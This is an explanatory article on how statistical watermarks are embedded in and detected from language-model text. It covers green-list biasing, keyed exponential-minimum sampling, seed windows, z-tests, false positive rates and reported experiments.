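# Watermarking the text of language models: hidden marks, preserved meaning, and why images are easier

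## How a language model chooses words and where a mark can hide

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording of a passage, too faint for readers to notice, that someone with a secret key can measure. A company that runs a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude) can put this pattern in the model's writing and later test whether a given essay or post probably came from it. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, intended such a test for teachers, website moderators and the companies themselves, which may want to keep machine-written text out of the data for their next models. Google was already marking Gemini's answers when Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). In *How Claude's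 text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic announced a mark for future Claude models, to comply with a European Union law. Marking text is difficult because the mark has to be in the words themselves, and changing a word can change the meaning.

### Tokens, chance and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's GPT had about 100,000 possible tokens in 2022, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. At each step, the model's neural network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. Ordinary software on the company's server then draws one token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This random draw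 is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

Anthropic gives the example of the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". Hardly anyone would continue with "sugary", but either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. Most readers would not care which, so the model uses a random number to choose. In contrast, "Mathematica" is the only correct way to continue "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…".

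Entropy measures this difference. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) first counts the random bits needed to draw a single token, which is −log₂ *p* if the model gave that token probability *p*. The entropy of the distribution is the average of this quantity over all possible tokens, weighted by probability. If "overcast" and "grey" each have probability one half, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If "Mathematica" has probability 0.99 and a single rival has the rest, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

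A language model's text can carry a watermark only where it has entropy, meaning that the model had a choice of words. When a prompt has only one possible answer, a mark would have to change that answer, and anyone could see the change. Program code, sums and exact quotations usually have low entropy. Proofreading also leaves little room for a mark, because nearly all the words in a lightly corrected essay are the writer's own, and only the handful of corrections can carry it. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human ratings can narrow their choices further, so progress in language models may leave less room for marks. Christ and colleagues cite linguistic research in which entropy per sentence or paragraph stays roughly constant through a text, which means that a passage twice as long offers about twice the room.

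### Seed, sampling step and detector

The mark hides in the random draw. Anthropic compares it to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at an arbitrary place, instead of rolling a die. The game feels no different, but an observer who has a record of the moves and thinks to check them against pi can work out afterwards where they came from.

Dathathri and colleagues divide a watermark of this sort into three parts. The first produces a seed, a number that stands in for the die roll at each step. In their experiments they compute it from the four most recent tokens and the secret key:

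*r*ₜ = *h*(*x*ₜ₋₄, *x*ₜ₋₃, *x*ₜ₋₂, *x*ₜ₋₁, *k*)

Here *x* stands for the tokens, *k* for the key and *h* for a pseudorandom function. The four tokens are the seed window. Because the window moves with the text, the seed keeps changing, and the mark may favour "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead take their random numbers from one long secret sequence that doesn't depend on the preceding words.

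A pseudorandom function always returns the same output for the same input and key, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Formally, an efficient program without the key submits inputs to either the keyed function or a truly random one, receives the outputs, and then answers yes or no. The function is pseudorandom if, for every such program, the probability of a yes differs between the two cases by only a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any power of the key's length as the key gets longer.

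The second part is a modified sampling step, which takes the next-token distribution and the seed and returns a token. The third is the detector, which recomputes the seed at each position in a finished passage from the text itself and scores how well the tokens agree with their seeds.

Aaronson described the special case in which several tokens are equally probable. Suppose there are two, "overcast" and "grey", and the seed gives every word in the vocabulary a number between 0 and 1. The marked model picks whichever of the two has the higher number. To anyone without the key, the choice looks like a coin toss. But the higher of two random numbers is 2/3 on average, while the number for a word chosen without the key is 1/2 on average. Over 100 such choices, chance typically moves the average of unmarked text by about 0.03, so a score near 0.67 stands out clearly. "Mathematica" adds only noise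 to the average, because the model had no alternative to choose from and the word's number is as likely to be low as high.

The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. This is necessary in practice, since a student who hands in an essay does not hand in the prompt. But without the prompt, the detector cannot reconstruct the model's probabilities, so it cannot determine which words were free choices and which were forced.

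The detector gives each text a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as marked. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked passages that the detector wrongly reports as marked. The detection rate is the share of marked passages that it finds. A higher threshold lowers both. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flagged everything would find every marked text. Dathathri and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 1% for their comparisons. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but it would mean about ten false alarms among 1,000 essays by students who used no AI. Christ and colleagues call such false accusations "completely unacceptable" and require that their own scheme have only a negligible chance of producing one.

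The simplest marks can only be present or absent. Others also carry a payload, extra bits that might encode a model version or a user's number. Anthropic says its mark holds nothing that identifies a user or an organisation.

### Metadata, hidden characters and guesses from style

People often confuse watermarks with several other techniques that do a similar job. One is metadata, a label attached to a file. When Claude produces a supported image file, for instance, Anthropic adds a cryptographically signed note under C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. The note leaves the picture unchanged, and any compatible tool can read it. Such a label is of limited help for text because, unlike a watermark, it is lost when someone copies the words into an email.

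Hidden characters stay in text when it is copied. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters computers display, contains several blank spaces that look alike and a Roman numeral nearly indistinguishable from a capital C. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that swap one look-alike for another and can store a good deal of information without altering a word. Unlike a mark in the choice of words, which needs no special characters, this kind of mark is in the encoding, so software that standardises characters erases it. Anyone who inspects the character codes can also find it and copy it into other texts.

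Classifiers such as Pangram use no key and instead detect machine-written text by its style, including habits such as overusing the word "quietly". Their great advantage is that they need no cooperation from the company that made the model, so they can be used on text from any source. But they depend on differences between human and machine prose, which may shrink as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues add that classifiers do poorly on kinds of text missing from their training data and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Kuditipudi and colleagues stress that nobody can guarantee a classifier's false positive rate in advance. A watermark detector's rate can be guaranteed because text written without the key has no connection with the keyed numbers, whatever its style.

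Instead of watermarking, a company could keep a database of everything its model writes. Aaronson thought this might even be necessary in serious criminal cases, but he saw two problems with it as a general method. Answering queries could reveal what other customers had used the model for, and a match proves little when the text is something like the first hundred prime numbers, which any competent source would write the same way.

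### Three meanings of a hidden mark

Anthropic describes its pattern as undetectable to the reader. Cryptographers use "undetectable" for a much stronger property, and many disputes about watermarks depend on which sense someone means.

A mark is imperceptible if readers cannot tell marked text from unmarked text, even if a computer can. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) raise the probability of words on a secret "green" list. This changes the model's behaviour, but they describe the signal as invisible to humans.

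Kuditipudi and colleagues call a watermark distortion-free if, averaged over the random key, the marked sampling step returns each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The toy scheme above meets this definition because, over all possible keys, "overcast" and "grey" are each chosen half the time. But a company uses only one key, so the same four preceding tokens always give the same seed, and the same word is always chosen. Somebody who sent the same prompt a hundred times might see "grey" every time at that point, where the unmarked model would have split about evenly between the two words.

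The same thing can happen within a single response when a phrase recurs. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that in earlier schemes with a seed window, the bias was easy to notice when prompts asked for, say, a list of 20 movies. Dathathri and colleagues mention text that falls into repeating loops. So a scheme can be distortion-free for each token and still produce text that a reader would find odd. Dathathri and colleagues object that the literature has used "distortion-free" in several senses, and they rank the definitions by strength. The weakest covers one token, a stronger one covers a whole response, and the strongest covers a series of responses. The stronger guarantees tend to make the mark harder to detect and require more computation.

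Christ and colleagues call a watermarking scheme undetectable if no efficient test can tell the marked model from the unmarked one without the key. In their definition, a program can query the original model and a second model, which is either the original again or the marked version. It can send both as many prompts as it has time for, choosing each based on earlier answers. The scheme is undetectable if the probability that the program answers "marked" differs only negligibly between the two cases.

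This rules out any loss of quality that a program could measure, since such a loss would be a way to win the contest. It also means that a response the model gives almost every time cannot carry a mark, because it appears too often for a change in its probability to go unnoticed. Christ and colleagues regard distortion-freeness as a weak guarantee, because correlations between responses can reveal the mark to anyone who collects enough of them, such as a rival who can query the model a million times. It may still be all that matters to a person who reads only one answer.

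### From editing finished text to marking during generation

The first text watermarks aimed only to be imperceptible, and they often failed. Around 2000, a group at Purdue University around the computer scientist Mikhail Atallah began swapping words in finished documents for synonyms that stood for 0 or 1. Atallah, Raskin and colleagues (2001), in *Natural Language Watermarking*, moved the bits into sentence structure and used a key to select the sentences. Lalai, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *From Intentions to Techniques*, illustrate one of the changes: "The chef cooked a delicious meal" becomes "It was the chef who cooked a delicious meal". Software of the time could not tell what a sentence meant. One synonym program avoided ambiguous words and so chose rare ones, replacing "nothing" with "nada". Topkara, Topkara and Atallah (2006), in *The Hiding Virtues of Ambiguity*,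 deliberately chose ambiguous words because they make a mark harder to undo. Their system could turn a petrol station "after the cant" (a slope in the road) into one "after the bank". They also pointed out that "survive" and "die" are both synonyms of "go", in different senses. Changing sentence structure could also distort the text. Topkara, Riccardi and colleagues, in *Natural Language Watermarking*, had software take apart and reassemble 683 news sentences without adding a mark, and the result scored 0.45 on a translation measure where 1 means identical. Some of that loss was harmless reordering, but not necessarily all of it.

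A language model removes much of this difficulty because it has already calculated how well each word fits the context. Unlike an editor of finished text, a model that marks as it writes has no original meaning to preserve, so its answer need only be one that it might have given without the mark. Kuditipudi and colleagues credit Venugopal and colleagues with a forerunner, a machine translation system that favoured translations with features that a statistical test could later detect. The idea took hold after 2022, when Aaronson, then at OpenAI, proposed replacing the random draw with a keyed one, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues followed with their green list. Marking during generation requires control of the sampling step, and Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that anyone without that control still has to alter the text afterwards, which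 risks changing its meaning.

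## Favouring a secret list of words

The simplest way to bias the random draw is to favour some words over others. Before each token, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and makes the green tokens more likely. Someone writing without the key doesn't know which tokens are green, so they use them only about as often as expected by chance. The marked model uses them more often, and the detector counts them.

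The seed, computed from the key and the last *h* tokens, starts a random number generator that shuffles the vocabulary. The first part of the shuffled vocabulary, a fraction γ (gamma), becomes the green list, and the rest is red. With 50,000 tokens and γ = 0.25, 12,500 tokens are green and 37,500 are red. The colours change with every new seed, and the detector repeats the shuffle at each position. The method also works without a secret key, which lets anyone run the detector but also lets them see which words carry the mark.

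### Banning the red words

The first, "hard" version marks half the vocabulary red at each step and bars the model from using it. A human writer uses a red token about half the time, so the chance of a person writing *T* tokens with no red ones is 1/2ᵀ. For 16 tokens that is 1 in 65,536, so a text as short as a tweet would be enough to identify the model.

This method causes problems when only one continuation is right. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama". If "Obama" is red, the model has to write something else. Each forced word has an even chance of being red, so a sentence with five of them would stay unchanged only once in 32 tries. Long names and technical terms are also affected, because the model writes them in several pieces and the first piece nearly determines the rest.

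*HATS* (2025) brings back the ban in a milder form, with three lists. Green tokens get a bonus, yellow tokens get a slight penalty, and only red tokens are banned. The red list is small, to avoid noticeable damage to the meaning. It therefore blocks forced words less often, but a red list with 5% of the vocabulary would still block one in 20.

### Raising the green scores

The "soft" version bans nothing. A language model's network first gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The soft method adds a constant δ (delta) to the score of every green token before this step. If *l* stands for the original scores, a green token *k* then has the probability

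*p̂*ₖ = exp(*l*ₖ + δ) / [Σ_red exp(*l*ᵢ) + Σ_green exp(*l*ᵢ + δ)]

and a red token has the same expression without the δ on top. In effect, each green token's weight grows by a factor of *e*^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2, and everything then shrinks to fit.

Suppose four words could follow "The weather today was cold and…" and only "overcast" is green. Its weight rises from 0.30 to 2.22. The three red words still have a combined weight of 0.70, so the new total is 2.92. Dividing each weight by this total gives the last column.

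| Next word | Colour | Unmarked | Marked, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | red | 40% | 14% |
| overcast | green | 30% | 76% |
| windy | red | 20% | 7% |
| wet | red | 10% | 3% |

All four words fit, so a reader loses little. "Grey" also remains twice as likely as "windy", because the method doesn't change the relative probabilities of words of the same colour.

Forced words are safer under the soft rule than under the ban, but not entirely safe. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a nearly certain token keeps the highest score whatever its colour, so software that always takes the top token will still choose it. If the software draws at random, a green rival still gets its bonus, and the risk to the forced word depends on how sure the model is of it. If the model gives "Mathematica" a 99% chance after "Principia" and a single rival 1%, the rival's chance rises to 7% when the rival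 is green and "Mathematica" is red. If the model had been 99.99% sure of "Mathematica", the rival's chance would have stayed below 0.1%.

The tilt also does not cancel out over different keys. With γ = 0.25, the rival's chance averaged over all possible lists is about 2%, twice its chance under the unmarked model. Being green can greatly raise the chance of a 1% word but barely changes that of a 99% word, so unlikely words become more likely on average and the method is not distortion-free. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove that the average surprise of the next token, as measured by the unmarked model, grows by at most a factor of 1 + (*e*^δ − 1)γ, which is 2.6 for γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. The distortion disappears when all tokens are equally likely or only one is possible.

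Adding a constant to the scores of green tokens is, in one sense, the best method possible. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) looked for the sampling rule that produces the most green tokens for a given amount of distortion. They measured distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between a token's marked and unmarked probability. (In the weather example it is about 0.65 bits.) The best rule is exactly the soft green list, with δ setting how much distortion the company accepts. In tests with 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each from Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, green lists gave the best detection for a given divergence. The soft green list is the best rule only when the distortion is limited under each single list. If a company only needs the marked probabilities to match the unmarked ones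 on average over all lists, other rules do better.

### Counting the green words

Let *G* be the number of green tokens in a passage of *T* tokens. If the writer had no key, each token is green with probability γ, so *G* should be close to γ*T*. The detector measures how far above that it is, in standard deviations:

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector counts 80, z is 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Assuming a normal distribution, an unmarked passage would score this high about once in two million times.

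The bell curve is only an approximation, and this far into the tail it makes false positives look rarer than they are. The exact binomial probability of 80 or more green tokens is about one in 450,000, nearly five times the bell curve's estimate. For this reason, *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) uses the exact calculation from among the options for green-list detectors. *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the first z-tests understated the false positive rate. Both probabilities are tiny, but the difference matters to a company that checks millions of texts and has promised a particular error rate.

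Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly set the threshold at z > 4, which nominally means 3 false alarms in 100,000 unmarked passages. In the example, any passage with 75 or more green tokens would count as marked.

The formula assumes that each token is an independent draw, which isn't true of repeated phrases. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human journalist who writes the name 30 times adds 30 green tokens to the count because of one chance assignment. The detector can avoid this by counting each combination of window and token only once. This can also make it more sensitive, because repeated phrases tend to have low entropy and so dilute the mark.

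Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, checked the assumption on unmarked text from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. Theory predicts that the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With γ = 0.25 and a window of one token, the measured values were 0.12 and 0.99. In a more complicated variant of the method they were −0.52 and 1.16, and Ceppi and Sanchez traced much of the discrepancy to the function that scrambles the token numbers. Implementers should therefore measure the false positive rate as well as calculate it.

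The detector's formula does not contain δ, so a company could use a large δ for stories and a small one for program code, or change these values later, and keep the same detector.

### How far back the seed should look

The length of the seed window is a compromise. With *h* = 1, there is one green list for each of the 50,000 possible preceding tokens, and the list for "the" is used every few words, so an outsider who collects enough text can begin to infer it. With *h* = 4, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible windows, and most never occur twice.

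A watermark survives editing better when its window is short. The detector can rebuild the list for a position only from the window the model used, so replacing one token disturbs its own position and the *h* positions after it. If an editor replaces one token in ten at random, 81% of positions keep both their token and their window when the window is one token long, but only 59% (0.9⁵) do when it is four tokens long. The remaining positions are green no more often than chance. For this simple way of using the window, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend two or three tokens.

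They also propose a rule in which a token's colour depends on the token itself and on one of the *h* tokens before it, chosen by a keyed calculation. Changing a token has a 1/*h* chance of disturbing each of the next *h* positions, so an edit spoils about one position besides its own, however long the window is. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) adopted a version with *h* = 4 for settings where the company wants to keep its lists secret, but used the plain one-token window for most of their experiments.

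This takes more computing time, because the software now has to work out a separate colour for every candidate. Ceppi and Sanchez found that the original program took 57% longer to generate text for a single request, even though it coloured only the 40 most likely candidates. Their version replaces the shuffle with an independent keyed coin toss for each token, which comes up green with probability γ. The size of the green list now varies, but they prove that the z-test works just as before. In their tests, this version added less than 1% to generation time while colouring the whole vocabulary.

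At the other extreme, the window has no tokens. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, draw one green list and use it at every position, a scheme they call Unigram. Adding δ and computing z work as before. An edit can now spoil only the position where it happens, so 90% of positions would survive in the example above, and reordering the words does not weaken the mark. Zhao and colleagues prove that the mark withstands twice as many edits as one with a one-token window.

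But an attacker now has only one list to discover. Zhao and colleagues accept that an attacker may learn to guess it, but they argue that exploiting this is harder in practice than it sounds, and suggest that a company could draw a new list now and then. Huang and Wan (2024), in *WaterPool*, see the same conflict behind all such designs. Using many different keys hides the mark, but the detector then has to recover the right key from a text that someone may have changed.

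With a fixed list, false alarms also depend partly on luck. "The" and the comma make up a large part of ordinary English. If both happen to be green, human writing will contain too many green tokens, and longer texts will give stronger false evidence of a watermark. *AutoMark* describes the more general problem that a detector may have the stated false positive rate on average over all keys but a much worse one for the key that a company actually uses. Counting each distinct word only once helps, but it leaves fewer tokens to count. Gloaguen and colleagues found, with a different sampling rule but the same kinds of window, that this loss can cancel out part of a very short window's advantage when text is edited.

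### The first experiments

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the soft method on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta. They took news-like web pages, cut off the end of each and had the model write a new ending of about 200 tokens, using a one-token window. The original endings served as the human comparison. Each setting produced about 500 marked texts, and these are the shares that the detector found at z > 4:

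| δ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 100% |

The detector flagged none of the 500 human endings in these runs, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.6%. The much smaller figure of 3 in 100,000 is a theoretical prediction, which 500 texts are too few to confirm.

The team could also predict roughly how many tokens would be green. If all tokens were equally likely, a share of γ*e*^δ / (1 + (*e*^δ − 1)γ) would be green, which is 88% for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The model has less choice in real text, which the team measured with a "spike entropy", the sum of *p*/(1 + *mp*) over all tokens, where *p* is a token's probability and *m* is a constant that depends on γ and δ. It is low when one token dominates. They proved that the expected green share is at least the 88% multiplied by the average spike entropy. That average was 0.807 in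 the experiment, so at least 142 of 200 tokens were expected to be green. The actual average was 159.5.

The detector missed 1.6% of texts at this setting, mostly ones with low entropy. In one, the model had reproduced an Australian sportsman's quotation almost word for word from its training data, and the score was −1.13, lower than chance would predict. Another, an ice hockey report full of dates and statistics, scored 2.40. The detector found every text in the three quarters with the highest spike entropy.

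The method worked even better with beam search, in which the software follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the best overall. This lets it find fluent wordings with many green tokens. With eight continuations, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, the detection rate rose from 76.7% to 87.3%.

Continuing a news story is an easy case because many endings will do, and OPT-1.3B is tiny by the standards of 2026, but the basic result has held up on a newer model. When Ceppi and Sanchez had Qwen3-8B continue 500 web texts with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the average z was 6.9. Raising δ to 5 increased it to 15.5 but made the text more than twice as surprising as unmarked text, as measured by a second model. The detector hardly needs the extra certainty, so the higher setting is hard to justify. Their test also used open-ended continuation, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works on code or short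 factual answers.

### Drawing the lists with more care

Later researchers have tried to lose less quality by choosing the lists more carefully. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) describes several attempts. One splits near-synonyms between the two lists. If "grey" and "overcast" always have opposite colours, the model has a suitable green word whichever list comes up. Others roughly balance the total probability of the two lists so that the good options don't all end up red. Neither approach can help with "Mathematica", since no division of the vocabulary can balance a word with 99% probability. Other methods train a network to set the strength of the mark for each token, but the detector then needs that network or a language model too, which loses some of the simplicity that made green lists attractive.

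According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), the mark that Anthropic announced for Claude is a version of Google's SynthID-Text. Instead of favouring a green list, SynthID-Text uses keyed random numbers to decide a contest between candidate words.

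## Choosing words with a secret key in place of chance

The method of using keyed numbers to choose between words dates from Aaronson's 2022 proposal. It replaces only the random draw and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas a green list alters them. Anthropic places Claude's watermark in the same family. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson recalls that people found it counterintuitive that this kind of watermark doesn't reduce the quality of the text.

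### A handicap for unlikely words

Picking the word with the highest keyed number works only when the words are equally probable. Otherwise, a rare word would be picked as often as a common one, so the rule has to make rare words less likely to be picked. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he wrote down the properties he wanted and worked backwards to a rule.

For each token *i* that could come next, let *p*ᵢ be the model's probability for it. Let *r*ᵢ be a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1, which the software computes from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate token itself. The software chooses the token with the largest value of

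*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ)

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller, and the rule uses larger powers for less likely tokens. It squares the number of a token with a 50% probability but raises the number of a 1% token to the hundredth power, so it can choose the 1% token only if that token's number is very close to 1.

Suppose that three words could follow "The weather today was cold and…", and the key gives them these numbers:

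| Next word | Probability *p* | Keyed number *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

"Windy" has the highest keyed number, but "overcast" is chosen once the handicap is applied. "Windy" would have needed a number above 0.86 to be chosen instead, and "grey" would have needed one above 0.69. If the preceding words were different, all three numbers would change and "grey" might be chosen. In the prototype that the engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built at OpenAI, each number depended on the candidate token and the four tokens before it.

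### Why each word keeps its probability

Taking logarithms turns the contest into a race. The token with the largest *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ) is also the one with the smallest value of *t*ᵢ = −ln(*r*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ, which we can treat as the token's finishing time. If *r*ᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that token *i* is still running at time *t* is

P(*t*ᵢ > *t*) = P(*r*ᵢ < *e*^(−*p*ᵢ*t*)) = *e*^(−*p*ᵢ*t*)

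This is the exponential distribution, which also describes the decay of a radioactive atom. Token *i* wins at time *t* if it finishes at that moment, which has probability density *p*ᵢ*e*^(−*p*ᵢ*t*), while every other token is still running. Multiplying these together gives

*p*ᵢ × *e*^(−*p*₁*t*) × *e*^(−*p*₂*t*) × … = *p*ᵢ*e*^(−*t*)

because the probabilities add up to 1. The area under *e*^(−*t*) from zero to infinity is also 1, so token *i* wins with probability exactly *p*ᵢ.

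Kuditipudi and colleagues include this proof in their paper and call the rule exponential minimum sampling. It is also commonly called the Gumbel-max trick, after an equivalent form in which the software adds −ln(−ln *r*ᵢ) to ln *p*ᵢ and picks the highest total. The added term follows a distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel.

When the context leaves little choice of word, the rule works better than a green list. If the model gives "Mathematica" a 99% chance and a rival 1%, the rule picks the rival for 1% of keys, whereas the soft green list doubled the rival's average chance. The proof assumes truly random numbers, but the software has only pseudorandom ones. As long as the software never gives the pseudorandom function the same input twice, a user could tell the difference only by breaking that function.

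### Adding up the score

The detector recomputes *r* for every token in a passage and adds up

*S* = Σ −ln(1 − *r*)

A token with *r* = 0.5 contributes 0.69, "overcast" with *r* = 0.80 contributes 1.61, and a token with *r* = 0.99 contributes 4.61. The score therefore gives most weight to numbers close to 1, which the chosen tokens tend to have. It doesn't use the probabilities *p*, which the detector doesn't have access to.

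Someone who writes without the key chooses words independently of *r*. For such text, *r* is uniform between 0 and 1, and so is 1 − *r*. The chance that −ln(1 − *r*) exceeds *t* is then *e*^(−*t*), which is again an exponential distribution, with an average of 1. So 200 unmarked tokens score about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14.

Marked text scores higher wherever more than one word was possible. If *n* candidates were equally likely, the chosen word adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* to the score on average, which is 1.5 for two candidates and 2.08 for four. A completely forced word adds 1 on average, the same as a word in unmarked text, so the total depends on the entropy of the passage.

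Kuditipudi and colleagues also analysed a simpler score, −ln *r*, which averages 1 for an unmarked token and exactly *p* for a marked one. That makes proofs easier, but Aaronson's score worked better in their experiments.

A company that finds the mark too weak has few ways to strengthen it. Wang (2025), in *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, points out that Aaronson's rule has no setting like the green list's δ and responds only to the temperature. A higher temperature strengthens the mark by giving the model more choice, but it also makes unlikely words more common. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so there is no random draw for the key to replace.

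### Distortion-free, but only on average over keys

A detector that has the key can find a mark even in text with exactly the same distribution as unmarked text. Wang explains this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. One can simulate the coin by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and calling heads if the number is below 0.7. The results look like those of an ordinary 70% coin, but someone who also sees the numbers can predict every toss. In the same way, the detector looks for agreement between the words and the key, which can't be seen from the words alone.

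With the company's one key, however, the model always writes "overcast" in the example above, although it gives the word a probability of only 30%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's original distribution is then log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7 bits. It was only about 0.65 bits for a green list with δ = 2 that favoured a word of the same probability. Wang notes that the green-list method limits the divergence for each individual list (to δ²/8 in natural units, or 0.72 bits here), while Aaronson's rule guarantees no limit once the key is fixed.

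This matters less in a text that never repeats itself, because each new window brings fresh numbers. They favour "grey" in one place and "windy" in another, and the result reads like an ordinary sample. Problems arise when a window recurs, because the same numbers then favour the same words again.

Then the numbers recur too. If the unmarked model faced the same even choice between "overcast" and "grey" twice, it would use the same word both times half the time. The marked model does so every time, whatever the key. It therefore gets the probabilities of the pair wrong, even though those for each word are correct. Researchers disagree about whether this makes Aaronson's scheme distortion-free. Wang lists it as such, but Kuditipudi and colleagues say it is not.

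If the same prompt always produced the same answer, a regenerate button would be useless. *GumbelSoft* (2024) warns that users may become frustrated with a model that keeps making the same recommendations.

Kuditipudi and colleagues showed the problem within a single answer by asking Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, for 20 possible titles for a paper on watermarking, with a seed window of one token. The model separates list items with the same comma or line break each time, so the first token of each item was chosen using the same keyed numbers, and the list degenerated into repetition. A longer window helped a great deal, but even with four tokens the text was sometimes noticeably repetitive. Once a marked text repeats a whole window, the next word is likely to be the same as before. If it is, the next window also repeats, and the text can get stuck in a loop.

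Repetition within an answer is fairly easy to fix. The software can log the windows it has used and make an ordinary random draw whenever one recurs. The repeated positions then carry no mark, but they would have added little evidence anyway.

Making separate answers differ requires some real randomness, which weakens the mark or distorts the text. Aaronson suggested drawing some tokens in the ordinary way, which weakens the mark. *GumbelSoft* uses the keyed numbers to adjust the probabilities, then draws a word at random from the result. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) calculates that such a double draw lowers the average chance of a word with a 90% probability to about 82%, so the rule no longer preserves the model's probabilities even on average over keys. More recent designs such as *TextSeal* (2026) alternate between two keys.

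### A long key instead of the preceding words

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of recurring windows by using a long secret sequence as their key. The sequence has *n* positions, each holding a random number for every token in the vocabulary. The first token of an answer uses the numbers at one position and the second uses those at the next, so a recurring comma doesn't bring back the same numbers. The contest works as in Aaronson's scheme. Averaged over keys, an answer of up to *n* tokens has exactly the same distribution as it would without the watermark.

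To vary the answers, the software starts at a random position in the key each time. A key with 256 positions allows up to 256 different answers to one prompt, but by the twentieth request, at least one starting position is more likely than not to have repeated.

The detector has no record of the starting position in the key or of whether somebody cut the passage from a longer answer. It slides the passage along the key, computes a score at every position and keeps the best match. A second version can also skip words in the passage or positions in the key. Without this, a single inserted word would misalign every later word with the key.

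Trying many positions makes it easier to find a good match by luck, so the detector repeats the whole search with fresh random keys. It then computes a p-value, which is the share of all the keys, including the real one, that match the text at least as well as the real one does. If unmarked text matches the real key no better than any other, it gets a p-value of 0.01 or less about 1% of the time. Unlike the z-test for green lists, this test doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models*, object that it takes thousands of repetitions. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoided most of that computation in their main experiments by comparing each text's score with one fixed set of scores from human writing.

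In those experiments, OPT-1.3B and another Meta model, LLaMA-7B, continued news-like web texts. For passages of only 35 tokens, the median p-value over 500 passages was still at or below 0.01 after random edits to between 40% and 50% of the tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this reliable detection, but up to half of the passages may have had p-values above 0.01. On unedited text, the keyed draw did slightly better than a green list with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, even though the green list distorts the text. Lengthening the key from 64 to 4,096 positions raised the number of tokens needed for detection by only four to eight.

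The results were much worse when the model answered instructions, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Kuditipudi and colleagues gave Alpaca-7B 200 instructions and allowed up to 200 tokens per answer. The median answer had about 100 tokens, and the detector found the watermark in only around 25% of the answers at p ≤ 0.01. The answers were longer than the 35-token passages, but their tokens were more predictable. The paper measures this with watermark potential, which is 1 minus the average probability of the tokens the model used. It was 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, 0.59 for LLaMA-7B and 0.67 for OPT-1.3B.

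The green list did noticeably better than the keyed draw on these answers, largely because it pushed the model towards less predictable wording, which a distortion-free mark can't do. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can reliably separate marked from unmarked passages when the text has little watermark potential.

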